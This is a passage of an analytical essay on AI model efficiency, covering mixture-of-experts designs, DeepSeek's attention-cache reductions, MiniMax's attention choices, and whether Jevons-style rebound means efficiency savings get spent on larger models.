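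All of the experts have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them. The experts of a single DeepSeek-V3 layer take up more than 21 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). Even though DeepSeek stores V4's expert parameters in 4 bits each, V4-Pro's experts need roughly 780 gigabytes. Mixture of experts uses more memory to reduce arithmetic, the opposite of SqueezeNet's trade. This design suits a developer whose scarce resource is arithmetic.

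### Cheaper models or bigger ones, 2017 to 2021

Shazeer and colleagues added experts to an older type of language model while holding its computation at about 8 million multiply-adds per word. Four experts ran for each word, regardless of the total number. With 4,096 experts, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, was 24% lower than with four.

They then tried larger budgets. These are their results after ten passes through the training text:

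| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Multiply-adds per word (millions) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 34.7 | 151 | 59 hours on 32 chips |
| Mixture of experts, small budget | 34.1 | 8.9 | 15 hours on 16 chips |
| Mixture of experts, large budget | 28.0 | 142.7 | 47 hours on 32 chips |

The small-budget model matched the earlier one with 6% of the arithmetic, while the large-budget model used nearly as much arithmetic as before and was much better. The same invention could therefore either cut costs or improve quality. The small-budget model saved less money than arithmetic, since multiply-adds fell 17-fold but chip-hours only eightfold. This is partly because the count leaves out the model's output layer and partly because the chips ran further below their peak speed. The team's stated goal of a trillion-parameter model suggests that it preferred to use the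 invention to improve quality.

Later Google teams also wanted larger models. Lepikhin and colleagues built a 600-billion-parameter model that translated 100 languages into English. It was 16 times as large as their 37.5-billion-parameter version but took only 3.6 times as much computation to train, or 22 core-years on Google's own AI chips. Their best dense model, which used all its parameters for every token, had only 2.3 billion parameters but took 235.5 core-years to train and translated less well.

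Fedus and colleagues said their guiding principle was to "maximize the parameter count" in a simple and computationally efficient way. They sent each token to a single expert, though earlier researchers had thought that a router needed at least two experts per token to learn from. Their design reached a set level of quality in 63 hours, while a dense model that did more arithmetic per token took 131 hours on the same hardware.

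Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, made energy part of the case. They wrote that scaling dense models further was becoming prohibitively expensive and consumed a great deal of energy. Their model has 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion, or 8%, are active for each token. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion:

| | GPT-3 | GLaM, full training | GLaM, stopped at about GPT-3's scores |
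|---|---|---|---|
| Training text (billions of tokens) | 300 | 600 | 280 |
| FLOPs per token (billions) | 350 | 180 | 180 |
| Training energy (MWh) | 1,287 | 456 | 213 |

Du and colleagues attribute GLaM's lower energy use to its architecture and to newer chips and software. Multiplying tokens by FLOPs per token gives almost the same amount of arithmetic for GPT-3 and the full GLaM run, so the fall from 1,287 to 456 megawatt-hours must have come almost entirely from hardware and software. The shorter GLaM run needed about half of GPT-3's arithmetic but only a sixth of its energy. By this rough estimate, the architecture and better training data together cut energy use by a factor of about two, and chips and software cut it by a factor of about three. Carbon emissions fell further, from 552 tonnes to 18.7, because GLaM's data centre also used cleaner electricity.

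A fairer test of the architecture is to compare GLaM with a dense model of 137 billion parameters that the team trained on the same data. With examples in the prompt, GLaM scored an average of 71.4 on 21 language-understanding tasks and the dense model scored 66.8, even though GLaM had 30% fewer active parameters.

### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek changed from dense models to mixtures of experts in 2024. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) described the design in *DeepSeekMoE* as a way to manage computing costs while adding parameters. They made two changes to Google's version. First, they split each expert into several smaller ones and used proportionally more of them at a time, which keeps the amount of computation constant. A router that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router picks eight of 64 and has more than 4.4 billion. Second,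 they had every token use certain experts, so that the others would not each have to learn the same common knowledge. In an early trial, a model with 145 billion parameters performed about as well as DeepSeek's dense 67-billion-parameter model while using 28.5% of the computation.

The table gives the size of the company's main models since then. The figures for the dense model and for the amount of text used to train V2 come from a survey, *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024), and the rest come from DeepSeek's own reports.

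| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share | Training text (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B (dense) | 2024 | 67 | 67 | 100% | 2 |
| V2 | 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% | 8.1 |
| V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 14.8 |
| V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | 33 |
| V4-Flash (smaller) | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 4.6% | 32 |

Total parameters grew about 24-fold from the dense model to V4-Pro. Active parameters fell by more than two thirds with V2, then rose to 49 billion in V4-Pro. That is more than twice V2's figure but 27% below the dense model's.

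Recent models achieve more with each active parameter, which supports the view that cost pressure yields cheaper models. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 64.4% on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of exam questions, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1 scored 52.8% with 11 times as many active parameters. V4-Flash has about a third of V3's active parameters and beats V3.2, an updated V3 of the same size, on most tests. The architecture is not the only reason, since V4-Flash also had more and better training text and a new training algorithm. Standard scaling formulas also still worked for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used them to estimate that training V3 took 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

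The same table supports the view that developers use efficiency gains to scale up. Active parameters multiplied by training tokens give a rough measure of training arithmetic. By this measure, V2 needed about 27% more than the dense model, because its training text was four times as long, and V4-Pro needed 12 times as much. The mixture-of-experts models needed less arithmetic per token than the dense model, but none needed less in total. DeepSeek also released a smaller model, V4-Flash, alongside V4-Pro, which is some evidence against this view, but training it still took about three times the dense model's arithmetic. The table cannot show what DeepSeek would have built without mixture of experts. A dense model of V4-Pro's size would need about 33 times as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro, so DeepSeek would probably have built something much smaller.

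### Memory traffic, networks and unstable training

Sharing each read of the parameters among many users is harder with a mixture of experts than with a dense model. V4-Pro's router picks six of 384 experts for each token, so each expert receives one token in 64 on average. For 32 tokens to share each read, the operator has to process 2,048 tokens at once, while a dense model would need only 32. A busy provider can do that, but a small one may not have enough traffic. Du and colleagues acknowledged that GLaM needed more chips than a dense model that does a similar amount of arithmetic, which made it more expensive to serve when traffic was low.

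Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts. Shazeer and colleagues worked out that the number of operations an expert does for each number sent over the network equals the width of its middle layer, so narrow experts leave chips waiting for data. In DeepSeek's version of this calculation for V4-Pro, each visit of a token to an expert takes 132 million operations and sends 21.5 kilobytes, or 6,144 operations per byte. If a chip can do no more than 6,144 operations in the time the network takes to move one byte, the transfers can overlap with the arithmetic and add no time.

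This conflicts with Dai and colleagues' finer division, because cutting an expert into four cuts its width to a quarter. DeepSeek has since made its experts wider. V2's were 1,536 units wide, according to *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026), and V4-Pro's are 3,072.

A mixture-of-experts model can run more slowly than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic. Fedus and colleagues matched the arithmetic per token of their mixture-of-experts model to that of a dense model. The dense model processed 1,600 training examples a second, while the mixture-of-experts model processed between 860 and 1,000, depending on the capacity factor.

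Training can also become unstable. When DeepSeek trained V4, the model's error sometimes shot up. The engineers traced these spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model did not prevent more spikes. They found two remedies: limiting the size of the values inside each expert, and choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. The second adds about 20% to training time while it is switched on, so they used it only after a spike. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either works.

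### How much quality the extra parameters buy

The extra parameters seem to help most with remembering facts, judging by DeepSeek's tests of four of its models before post-training. The newest, V4.1-Flash, is described in a second DeepSeek report (2026). It uses 16 billion parameters to write a token but only 8 billion to read one, because most of a prompt passes through just half of its layers. It also looks things up in a separate table of 196 billion parameters, which the total below leaves out.

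| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 671 | 284 | 552 | 1,600 |
| Active parameters when writing (billions) | 37 | 13 | 16 | 49 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 64.5 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 87.5 |

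V4-Pro scores 25 percentage points higher than V4-Flash on the factual questions, but only seven points higher in mathematics and the same on the puzzles. V4.1-Flash has just three billion more active parameters than V4-Flash and scores 12 points higher on facts. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of parameter count, because the training text also changed. V3.2 has more than twice as many total parameters as V4-Flash but scores slightly lower on facts.

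In a cleaner test, Du and colleagues trained versions of one small model on the same data with between one and 256 experts per layer. Adding experts raised total parameters from 1.7 billion to 105 billion but active parameters only from 1.7 billion to 1.9 billion, and scores generally improved.

Storing more parameters cannot fully make up for using fewer of them at a time. The largest Switch Transformer had about 1.5 trillion parameters but used only 1.5 billion per token. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 47.5% even after extra training on the task. GLaM had fewer parameters in total but used 64 times as many per token, and it scored 75.8% after seeing one example. The two models differ in other ways, but Du and colleagues attribute the gap to GLaM's much larger experts.

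Dai and colleagues treat the performance of a dense model with the same total number of parameters as the upper limit for a mixture. Their 2-billion-parameter mixture came close to it. Nobody has published such a comparison for a model of V4-Pro's size, because it would require training a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

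## Cost pressure as a source of cheaper designs: the memory cost of long texts

Mixture of experts makes the feed-forward half of a Transformer layer cheaper to run but doesn't change the other half, attention. Attention is a small part of the total cost in a short conversation, but its cost per token rises with the length of the text. AI agents work with very long texts because they reread files, web pages and the results of their own earlier steps.

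### How attention works

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It then updates the token in three steps:

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token.
2. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one, as a mixture-of-experts router does.
3. It adds up the values of those tokens, weighted by their shares.

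After the words "The keys to the cabinet", for example, giving "keys" a large share of the attention helps the model continue with "are" instead of "is". A layer does this many times in parallel with different queries, keys and values. Each copy is called a head, and different heads learn to pick up different connections.

Each token is compared with itself and every token before it, so a text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head. The number of comparisons grows quadratically with the length of the text, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 500 billion for a million.

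The length at which this starts to matter depends on the model. Qwen-2.5 72B, a dense model from Alibaba, has 80 layers with 64 heads each. For every earlier token, a head does 128 multiply-adds to compare the query with the key and 128 more to add in the value. Each earlier token therefore adds 2 × 128 × 64 × 80, or about 1.3 million, multiply-adds to the work of processing the next one. Beyond about 55,000 tokens, attending to earlier tokens takes more arithmetic than applying the model's 72 billion parameters.

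### The attention cache

A language model writes one token at a time. Recomputing the keys and values of the whole text for each new token would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the attention cache. The cache grows with every token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and "heads" counts only those that have keys and values of their own. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, its newest small model, needs 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than its first model. That implies about 389,000 bytes for the first model, and the formula gives the same figure for 95 layers with eight heads of 128 numbers, stored in two bytes each:

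2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes

For a text of a million tokens, the first model's design would need a cache of 389 gigabytes, while V4.1-Flash needs one of 0.89 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the older cache would need five of them, plus memory for the model itself.

The cache also takes time to read. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that Qwen-2.5 72B stores 327,680 bytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 33 gigabytes, and with ordinary attention the model has to read all of it to write the next token. At three terabytes a second, roughly the speed of an H100's memory, reading it takes 11 milliseconds, during which the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle.

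### Sharing keys and values between heads

Noam Shazeer, the lead author of the 2017 Google paper on mixture of experts, proposed a remedy two years later. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out how much memory traffic a model causes per arithmetic operation while it writes. The ratio is roughly

n/d + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and b is the number of texts the chip processes together. A provider can shrink 1/b by serving more users at a time. The term n/d comes from the cache, which users cannot share, so only a shorter text or a smaller cache reduces it.

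In Shazeer's multi-query attention, each head keeps its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. This divides the size of the cache, and the term n/d, by the number of heads. He tested it on English-to-German translation with eight heads, enlarging the feed-forward layers to match the standard model's 211 million parameters. The time to write a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, and the translation score fell from 26.7 to 26.5. A model with one ordinary head, which shrinks the cache just as much, scored 25.8.

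Multi-query attention hardly changed training time, which was 13.0 microseconds per token compared with 13.2 without it. Its appeal therefore comes from lower serving costs.

Larger models usually have more heads, and sharing one set of keys and values among all of them is then a more drastic cut. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, found that models trained with multi-query attention from the start suffered frequent jumps in error and broke down when the team trained them further on long inputs. Their alternative, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups and gives each group one set of keys and values. They converted an existing Google model, T5, by averaging the keys and values within each group and training it for another 5% of its original pre-training steps. These are their results, with quality averaged over summarisation, translation and question answering:

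| Model | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5 Large, ordinary attention | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| T5 XXL, ordinary attention | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5 XXL, multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5 XXL, grouped-query, eight groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |

Grouped-query attention made the largest model, T5 XXL, more than five times faster and lowered its score by a tenth of a point. The converted model also ran faster than the smaller T5 Large and scored higher. A provider that could only afford to serve T5 Large could therefore have switched to the converted XXL and saved money. Ainslie and colleagues warned that the automatic scores they used to judge summaries are flawed, so small differences in quality may not mean much.

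### Latent attention

In 2024, DeepSeek introduced another way to shrink the cache, multi-head latent attention, with its V2 model. The model compresses each token's keys and values for all heads into one short list of numbers, the latent vector, and stores only that. Each head has its own parameters for recovering its key and value from the latent vector. In practice, the software combines this recovery with the calculation of the queries and outputs, so it never has to compute the full keys and values.

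DeepSeek's V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers: 512 for the latent vector and 64 that record the token's position. In two bytes each, that comes to

61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek compare this with 516,096 bytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention. Latent attention accounts for only part of that 7.3-fold difference, because Llama also has 126 layers, about twice as many as V3. Each layer of V3 stores 1,152 bytes per token, compared with 4,096 for Llama, so latent attention reduces the memory per layer by a factor of about 3.6.

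The smaller cache requires more arithmetic. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) reports that latent attention does more computation per byte of cache than grouped-query attention, so arithmetic tends to limit its speed when a model generates text. Latent attention eased the memory shortage that had troubled Shazeer, but the number of comparisons still grew quadratically with the length of the text, because each new token was compared with every earlier one.

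### Reading only part of the text

DeepSeek dealt with the comparisons in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Its method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, works in three steps for each new token:

1. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, using few heads and 8-bit arithmetic.
2. The software keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The model applies ordinary attention to those tokens and ignores the rest.

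In a text of 128,000 tokens, the full calculation covers 1.6% of the tokens. The indexer still scores all of them, so part of the computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text, but each of the indexer's comparisons takes much less computation.

DeepSeek added sparse attention to a finished model, V3.1. It first trained only the indexer, to imitate the weights ordinary attention gave each token, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of what it had used for V3. Nothing else in the architecture changed, so comparing the two models is a fairly clean test of sparse attention. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance on short or long texts. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, the two models received similar ratings. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four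 points higher, although the extra training may have helped.

Sparse attention reduces what a model reads, but the whole cache must be kept because, as Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanSparse*, a token skipped now may be selected later. The indexer also needs a short key for every position, and earlier systems kept all of these keys in the chip's fast memory even when they moved the rest of the cache elsewhere. Pan and colleagues moved the full keys out too and left only compact approximations on the chip for a first search. With texts of 950,000 tokens, their system served almost three times as many users at once as the system they compared it with.

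### Storing less of the text

In V4, which it released in 2026, DeepSeek compressed the text itself as well as the entry for each token. V4 alternates between two kinds of layer:

- Layers with compressed sparse attention merge every four tokens into one cache entry. An indexer then picks the most relevant entries, 512 of them in V4-Flash. A million tokens become 250,000 entries, of which each new token reads about one in 500.
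- Layers with heavily compressed attention merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all of them, about 7,800 for a million tokens.

Each entry is a weighted average whose weights the model computes. Both kinds of layer also keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most and a token could not otherwise attend to earlier tokens in its own unfinished block.

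DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute per token and 10% of its cache, even though it has a third more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the compute and 7% of the cache. Part of the saving comes from storing most of the numbers in one byte instead of two. The comparison favours V4 because DeepSeek trained V3.2 on texts of only 128,000 tokens, and attention accounts for less of the compute on shorter texts. For short conversations, V4-Pro probably needs more compute per token than V3.2.

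V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing cache entries between layers. Of its 40 layers, only four store entries for the whole text. The other layers reuse theirs, except for the first two, which see only recent tokens. Three of the four storing layers merge two tokens into one entry, and the fourth keeps one entry per token, so the model stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. DeepSeek's figures are detailed enough to rebuild the total:

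- An entry has 512 numbers of 4 bits each, plus one byte of scaling information for every 16 numbers: 256 + 32 = 288 bytes.
- Its index key has 128 numbers of 4 bits, plus four bytes of scaling information: 64 + 4 = 68 bytes.
- 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token.

The first DeepSeek model stored 95 entries per token, one for each layer, at 4,096 bytes each. Storing fewer entries accounts for a 38-fold saving and making them smaller for a further 11.5-fold, which together give 437. In these figures, a gigabyte is a billion bytes:

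| Model | Attention design | Bytes per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | grouped-query | 516,096 | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek's first model | grouped-query | 389,120 | 389 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | grouped-query | 327,680 | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent | 70,272 | 70 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | compressed, sparse, shared between layers | 890 | 0.89 GB |

The 890 bytes do not include the windows of recent tokens, whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The amount of arithmetic needed to write a token now hardly depends on the text's length either. DeepSeek calculates that it rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

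DeepSeek saw no systematic decline in quality from the compression in its own tests, but it warns that the model could select the wrong entries in untested situations. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 before post-training, while V4-Flash, with four times the cache, scored 44.7 and V4-Pro scored 51.5. V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many total parameters as V4-Flash and was trained on 40% more data, which could hide a small loss from compression.

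### Why DeepSeek wanted a smaller cache

An agent that works on a task for hours sends its whole history back to the model at every step. To avoid processing that history again, DeepSeek saves a cache of it on disk for at least 72 hours and reloads it when the agent returns. This makes storage and data transfer a large part of the cost of serving agents. DeepSeek describes the demands of long texts on computing, storage and bandwidth as "the primary bottleneck to further lowering deployment costs". It also says that sparse attention cut the arithmetic, which made storage and data movement more prominent.

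For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek therefore reduced what it keeps on disk to about an eighth of what V4-Flash needed. Sharing entries between layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers together gave a fourfold reduction. The rest came from no longer saving the windows of recent tokens on disk. If a window is missing when an agent resumes, the model rebuilds it approximately by reprocessing the last 128 tokens of the saved text.

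The order of these designs fits the theory of induced innovation. Shazeer reduced memory traffic when it was the bottleneck. DeepSeek reduced comparisons when long texts made them computationally demanding, then turned to storage once the comparisons took little computation. This is a stronger case than the phone networks in one respect, because the designers named the scarce resource each time and measured how much of it they saved.

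DeepSeek planned to use the savings for more than lower bills. Its V4 report presents cheaper processing of long texts as a way to let models reason for longer, and it calls V4.1-Flash "a new starting point for our continued scaling efforts", with more data, larger models and more reinforcement learning to come. Some of the saving had already gone into longer texts. V4-Pro accepts eight times as much text as DeepSeek had trained V3.2 to handle and needs a tenth of the cache per token, so filling its whole window takes about 80% as much memory as filling V3.2's.

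### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax gave up a more efficient attention design over concerns about quality. Its MiniMax-01 and M1 models used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. In October 2025 it released M2, a 230-billion-parameter model that returned to full attention, in which every token attends to all earlier ones. MiniMax (2025) explained that in a real industrial system efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it clearly beats full attention.

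One difficulty was that a cheaper design can match full attention on standard tests and still do worse on the tasks customers care about, as MiniMax's engineers wrote in an analysis published by LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for serving models. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the shortcuts MiniMax tried for M2 badly damaged multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several scattered pieces of information. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the company also tested and rejected a mixture of full attention and sliding windows, which let each token attend only to its recent neighbours.

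This choice increased M2's memory use. Raschka lists 62 layers for M2, with eight sets of keys and values in each, and a maximum text length of 196,608 tokens. If each key and value has the usual 128 numbers, stored in two bytes each, a text of that length needs a cache of about 50 gigabytes. MiniMax dropped the cost-saving method that hurt reasoning but kept two that did little harm, grouped-query attention and a mixture of experts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company chose the mixture of experts after benchmarking it against alternatives.

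tscholak (2025), a researcher whose team was building models that mix full and efficient attention, argued in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had never said efficient attention was finished, although some readers had taken M2 as proof of that. MiniMax had written that it was still working on efficient attention, and within a year it changed course again. Its engineers described a new design in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), and VentureBeat reported that the next model, M3, would use sparse attention and respond up to 15.6 times faster. The M2 episode is therefore good evidence that quality can override cost for one generation of a model, but it gives little reason to think full attention will last.

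### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size memory

The most radical saving is to drop the growing cache altogether. Linear attention does this by leaving out the step that turns scores into shares, or by replacing it with something simpler. Without that step, the result for a query q is

(q · k₁)v₁ + (q · k₂)v₂ + (q · k₃)v₃ + …

where k and v are the keys and values of the earlier tokens. The query appears in every term, so the model can combine all the keys and values into a single table beforehand and multiply each new query by that table. When a token arrives, the model adds its key and value to the table and forgets them.

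With keys and values of 128 numbers, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head. An ordinary cache adds 256 numbers per head for each token, so the table is smaller after 64 tokens and never grows. But the table can keep at most 128 unrelated keys apart. In longer texts, entries start to interfere with each other, and the model may fail to recall an exact name or number. State-space models, whose update rules come from the mathematics of systems that change over time, also have a fixed-size memory and a similar weakness.

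Hybrids use a fixed-size memory in some layers and ordinary or sparse attention in others, so that a few layers can still look up individual tokens. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 59 model releases from 14 families up to September 2026, as well as the 11 strongest open models. Developers were increasingly mixing different kinds of attention across layers, and some had begun to reuse one layer's cache entries in another. The designs were becoming more varied, and the strongest open models still relied on looking up individual tokens. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, selected the releases by hand and did not try to show that a model's attention design caused its quality, so their survey is better evidence of what developers choose than of what works best.

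If recall is the weak point of fixed-size memories, another option is to keep individual tokens but store each one in fewer places. Fu, Wang and Li (2026), in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, applied the idea behind mixture of experts to attention heads. A router sends each token to eight of 32 heads, and each head stores and reads only the tokens it receives. Compared with 32 ordinary heads, the cache is a quarter of the size. A new token reads about a sixteenth as many entries, because it uses a quarter of the heads and each holds about a quarter of the text. In their tests, such models could score higher than ordinary ones with the same total number of parameters. The largest model had 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as M2, so it is unclear whether the result holds for models that companies sell.

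## The view that savings are spent on larger models

DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses fewer parameters for each token than the company's dense model of 2024, yet training it took far more arithmetic. Many critics of the AI industry see this as the normal result of an efficient design. Their argument, which is older than computers, is that developers put the savings into larger models and wider use.

### Jevons on coal

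In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons rejected the hope, common among people worried about Britain's coal supply, that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically meant using less of it.

His main example was the blast furnace. If ironmasters find a way to smelt iron with less coal, their profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron then falls and people buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that together they burn more coal than before. Even if coal use does not rise in the iron trade, cheaper iron helps other coal-burning trades grow.

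Jevons reported that Scottish ironmasters had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, while their total coal consumption had risen tenfold. Their iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. He described a similar pattern in steam power. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that few people could afford to run it, so it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers made engines ten to fifteen times more efficient in less than a century, and steam power spread to mines, mills and town drains.

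Jevons made an exception for coal burned at home, which was about a third of the total. He thought households could cut their use and that most of the saving would last. Home use probably differs because a family with a better grate has little use for thirty times as much warmth, while a country can find uses for thirty times as much iron.

Jevons's figures cannot show how much of the growth came from efficiency. A writer he quoted on the iron trade attributed only part of that growth to the new smelting process. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

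The same difficulty affects modern versions of the argument. In *The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy*, Oman, Espagne and Fressoz (2026) found that the world has used more resources in total as it has used them more efficiently. Consumption rose over the long run for every energy source and material they considered except sheep's wool, asbestos and mercury. But population and incomes grew enormously over the same period, and Oman and colleagues warn against treating the pattern as an economic law.

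### When a saving becomes an increase

A short calculation shows when rebound exceeds the expected saving. Suppose a new design gets η times as much service, such as tokens, from each unit of a resource, such as compute. Let ε be the price elasticity, which measures how strongly use responds to price.

1. If the resource is the only cost and the seller passes on the whole saving, the price of the service falls to 1/η of what it was.
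2. Use of the service then rises by a factor of η^ε.
3. Each unit of service needs only 1/η as much of the resource, so total resource use changes by a factor of

η^ε × 1/η = η^(ε−1)

When efficiency doubles, η is 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, resource use changes by a factor of 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71, a fall of 29% instead of the 50% an engineer might have expected. With an elasticity of 1.2, the factor is 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, so resource use rises by 15%.

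| Price elasticity | Resource use after efficiency doubles | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | falls 29% | 41% |
| 1 | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.2 | rises 15% | 130% |

Greater efficiency still reduces total resource use if the elasticity of demand for computation is below one. If the elasticity is above one, total use rises, which is the Jevons paradox in the strict sense.

The calculation assumes that the resource is the only cost, which is roughly true of compute but not of electricity. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a token. A chip that uses half the electricity but costs the same and runs at the same speed lowers the price by only 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, use rises by about 6%, and total electricity use falls by 47%. But an architecture that halves the arithmetic can halve the price, because it saves both chips and electricity. Cheaper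 architectures are therefore more likely to backfire than chips that merely use less power.

The formula also covers only direct rebound, in which people buy more of a service that has become cheaper. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, describe two wider kinds. In an indirect rebound, the saving leads to more use of something else, as when drivers use their fuel savings to fly more. Their AI example is speakers and refrigerators with AI functions, which encourage people to replace devices that still work. In an economy-wide rebound, a cheaper technology changes how whole industries produce things. Both are hard to measure, and the paper does not estimate their size for AI.

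In producer rebound, a developer spends the savings from efficiency on a larger model. A laboratory with a fixed training budget of $50 million will buy twice as much compute when the price of compute halves. Its elasticity is exactly one, so its spending stays the same however efficient its methods become. Spending rises only if the budget grows. Efficiency may cause that growth by making a larger model look like a better investment, but budgets also grow because investors are optimistic or because a rival has released something better.

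### Why a saving might lead to more computing

Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained AlexNet on two graphics cards. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, point out that this was a huge gain in efficiency, because a few graphics cards could now compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. But later developers used more and more graphics cards for longer and longer, and the newest language models needed millions of chip-hours, so AI research did not become cheap enough for everyone to take part.

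Varoquaux and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models had grown much faster than hardware had improved. In 2013 a game console could have trained such a model in a day, but by 2020 the largest training runs needed more than a day on the world's largest supercomputer. They also found that the largest models were doubling in size every five months, while the price of a gigabyte of memory had hardly changed in a decade. If developers had only been spending their savings, the cost of training would have stayed level. It rose, so they must also have been spending new money.

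Varoquaux and colleagues attribute much of that new money to a belief that bigger models are better. Researchers win recognition by beating records on standard tests, reviewers ask for large-scale experiments, and investors treat size as a sign of quality. This explanation supports the view that savings go into larger models, but it weakens the link with Jevons. If that belief drives the growth, models might have grown almost as quickly without the efficiency gains, for as long as the money lasted.

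The same team found that on many tasks, including finding objects in photographs and outlining organs in medical scans, performance levels off as models grow. A developer working on such a task has little reason to spend a saving on a larger model. This fits the history of neural networks for phones, where designers kept producing small classifiers after larger ones had stopped gaining much accuracy.

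Luccioni and colleagues put more weight on prices and business incentives. Nvidia's chips became more efficient, yet the company shipped 3.7 million of them in 2024, over a million more than the year before. Data centres' total electricity consumption rose even though they wasted less on cooling. Techniques such as processing many users' requests together made each request cheaper and let companies offer larger models to more people. Luccioni and colleagues therefore reject a 2022 forecast by David Patterson and others at Google that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink as hardware and methods improved.

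They are more careful than some who cite them, calling a net increase "highly plausible" rather than certain. They also accept the economist Steve Sorrell's criticism that the Jevons paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, economic growth and behaviour affect each other. Their examples show efficiency and total use rising together, as the paradox predicts, but the same pattern would appear if demand were growing for other reasons.

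### Efficiency and growth inside Meta

A company that records its own savings can give better evidence. In *Sustainable AI*, Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues (2022) studied AI at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In one case, Meta's engineers cut the power needed to run a translation model 810-fold by storing frequently used results, moving to graphics chips and improving the software.

Across all of Meta's AI work, better models, software, data centres and chips cut power use by an average of 20% every six months. Four such cuts leave 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the original power, a saving of 59%. But Meta kept expanding its AI work, and Wu and colleagues put the net reduction after two years at 28.5%. About half of the expected saving had gone:

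1 − 28.5 ÷ 59 ≈ 52%

Wu and colleagues call this an example of the Jevons paradox and add that Meta's total demand for electricity for AI kept rising. Demand could rise despite the 28.5% reduction if that figure is relative to what Meta would have used without the improvements. Their chart suggests it is, since it compares optimised power use with a baseline. A rebound of 52% is large, but well short of the 100% at which efficiency stops saving anything. It is probably an overestimate, because some of the new work would have come anyway.

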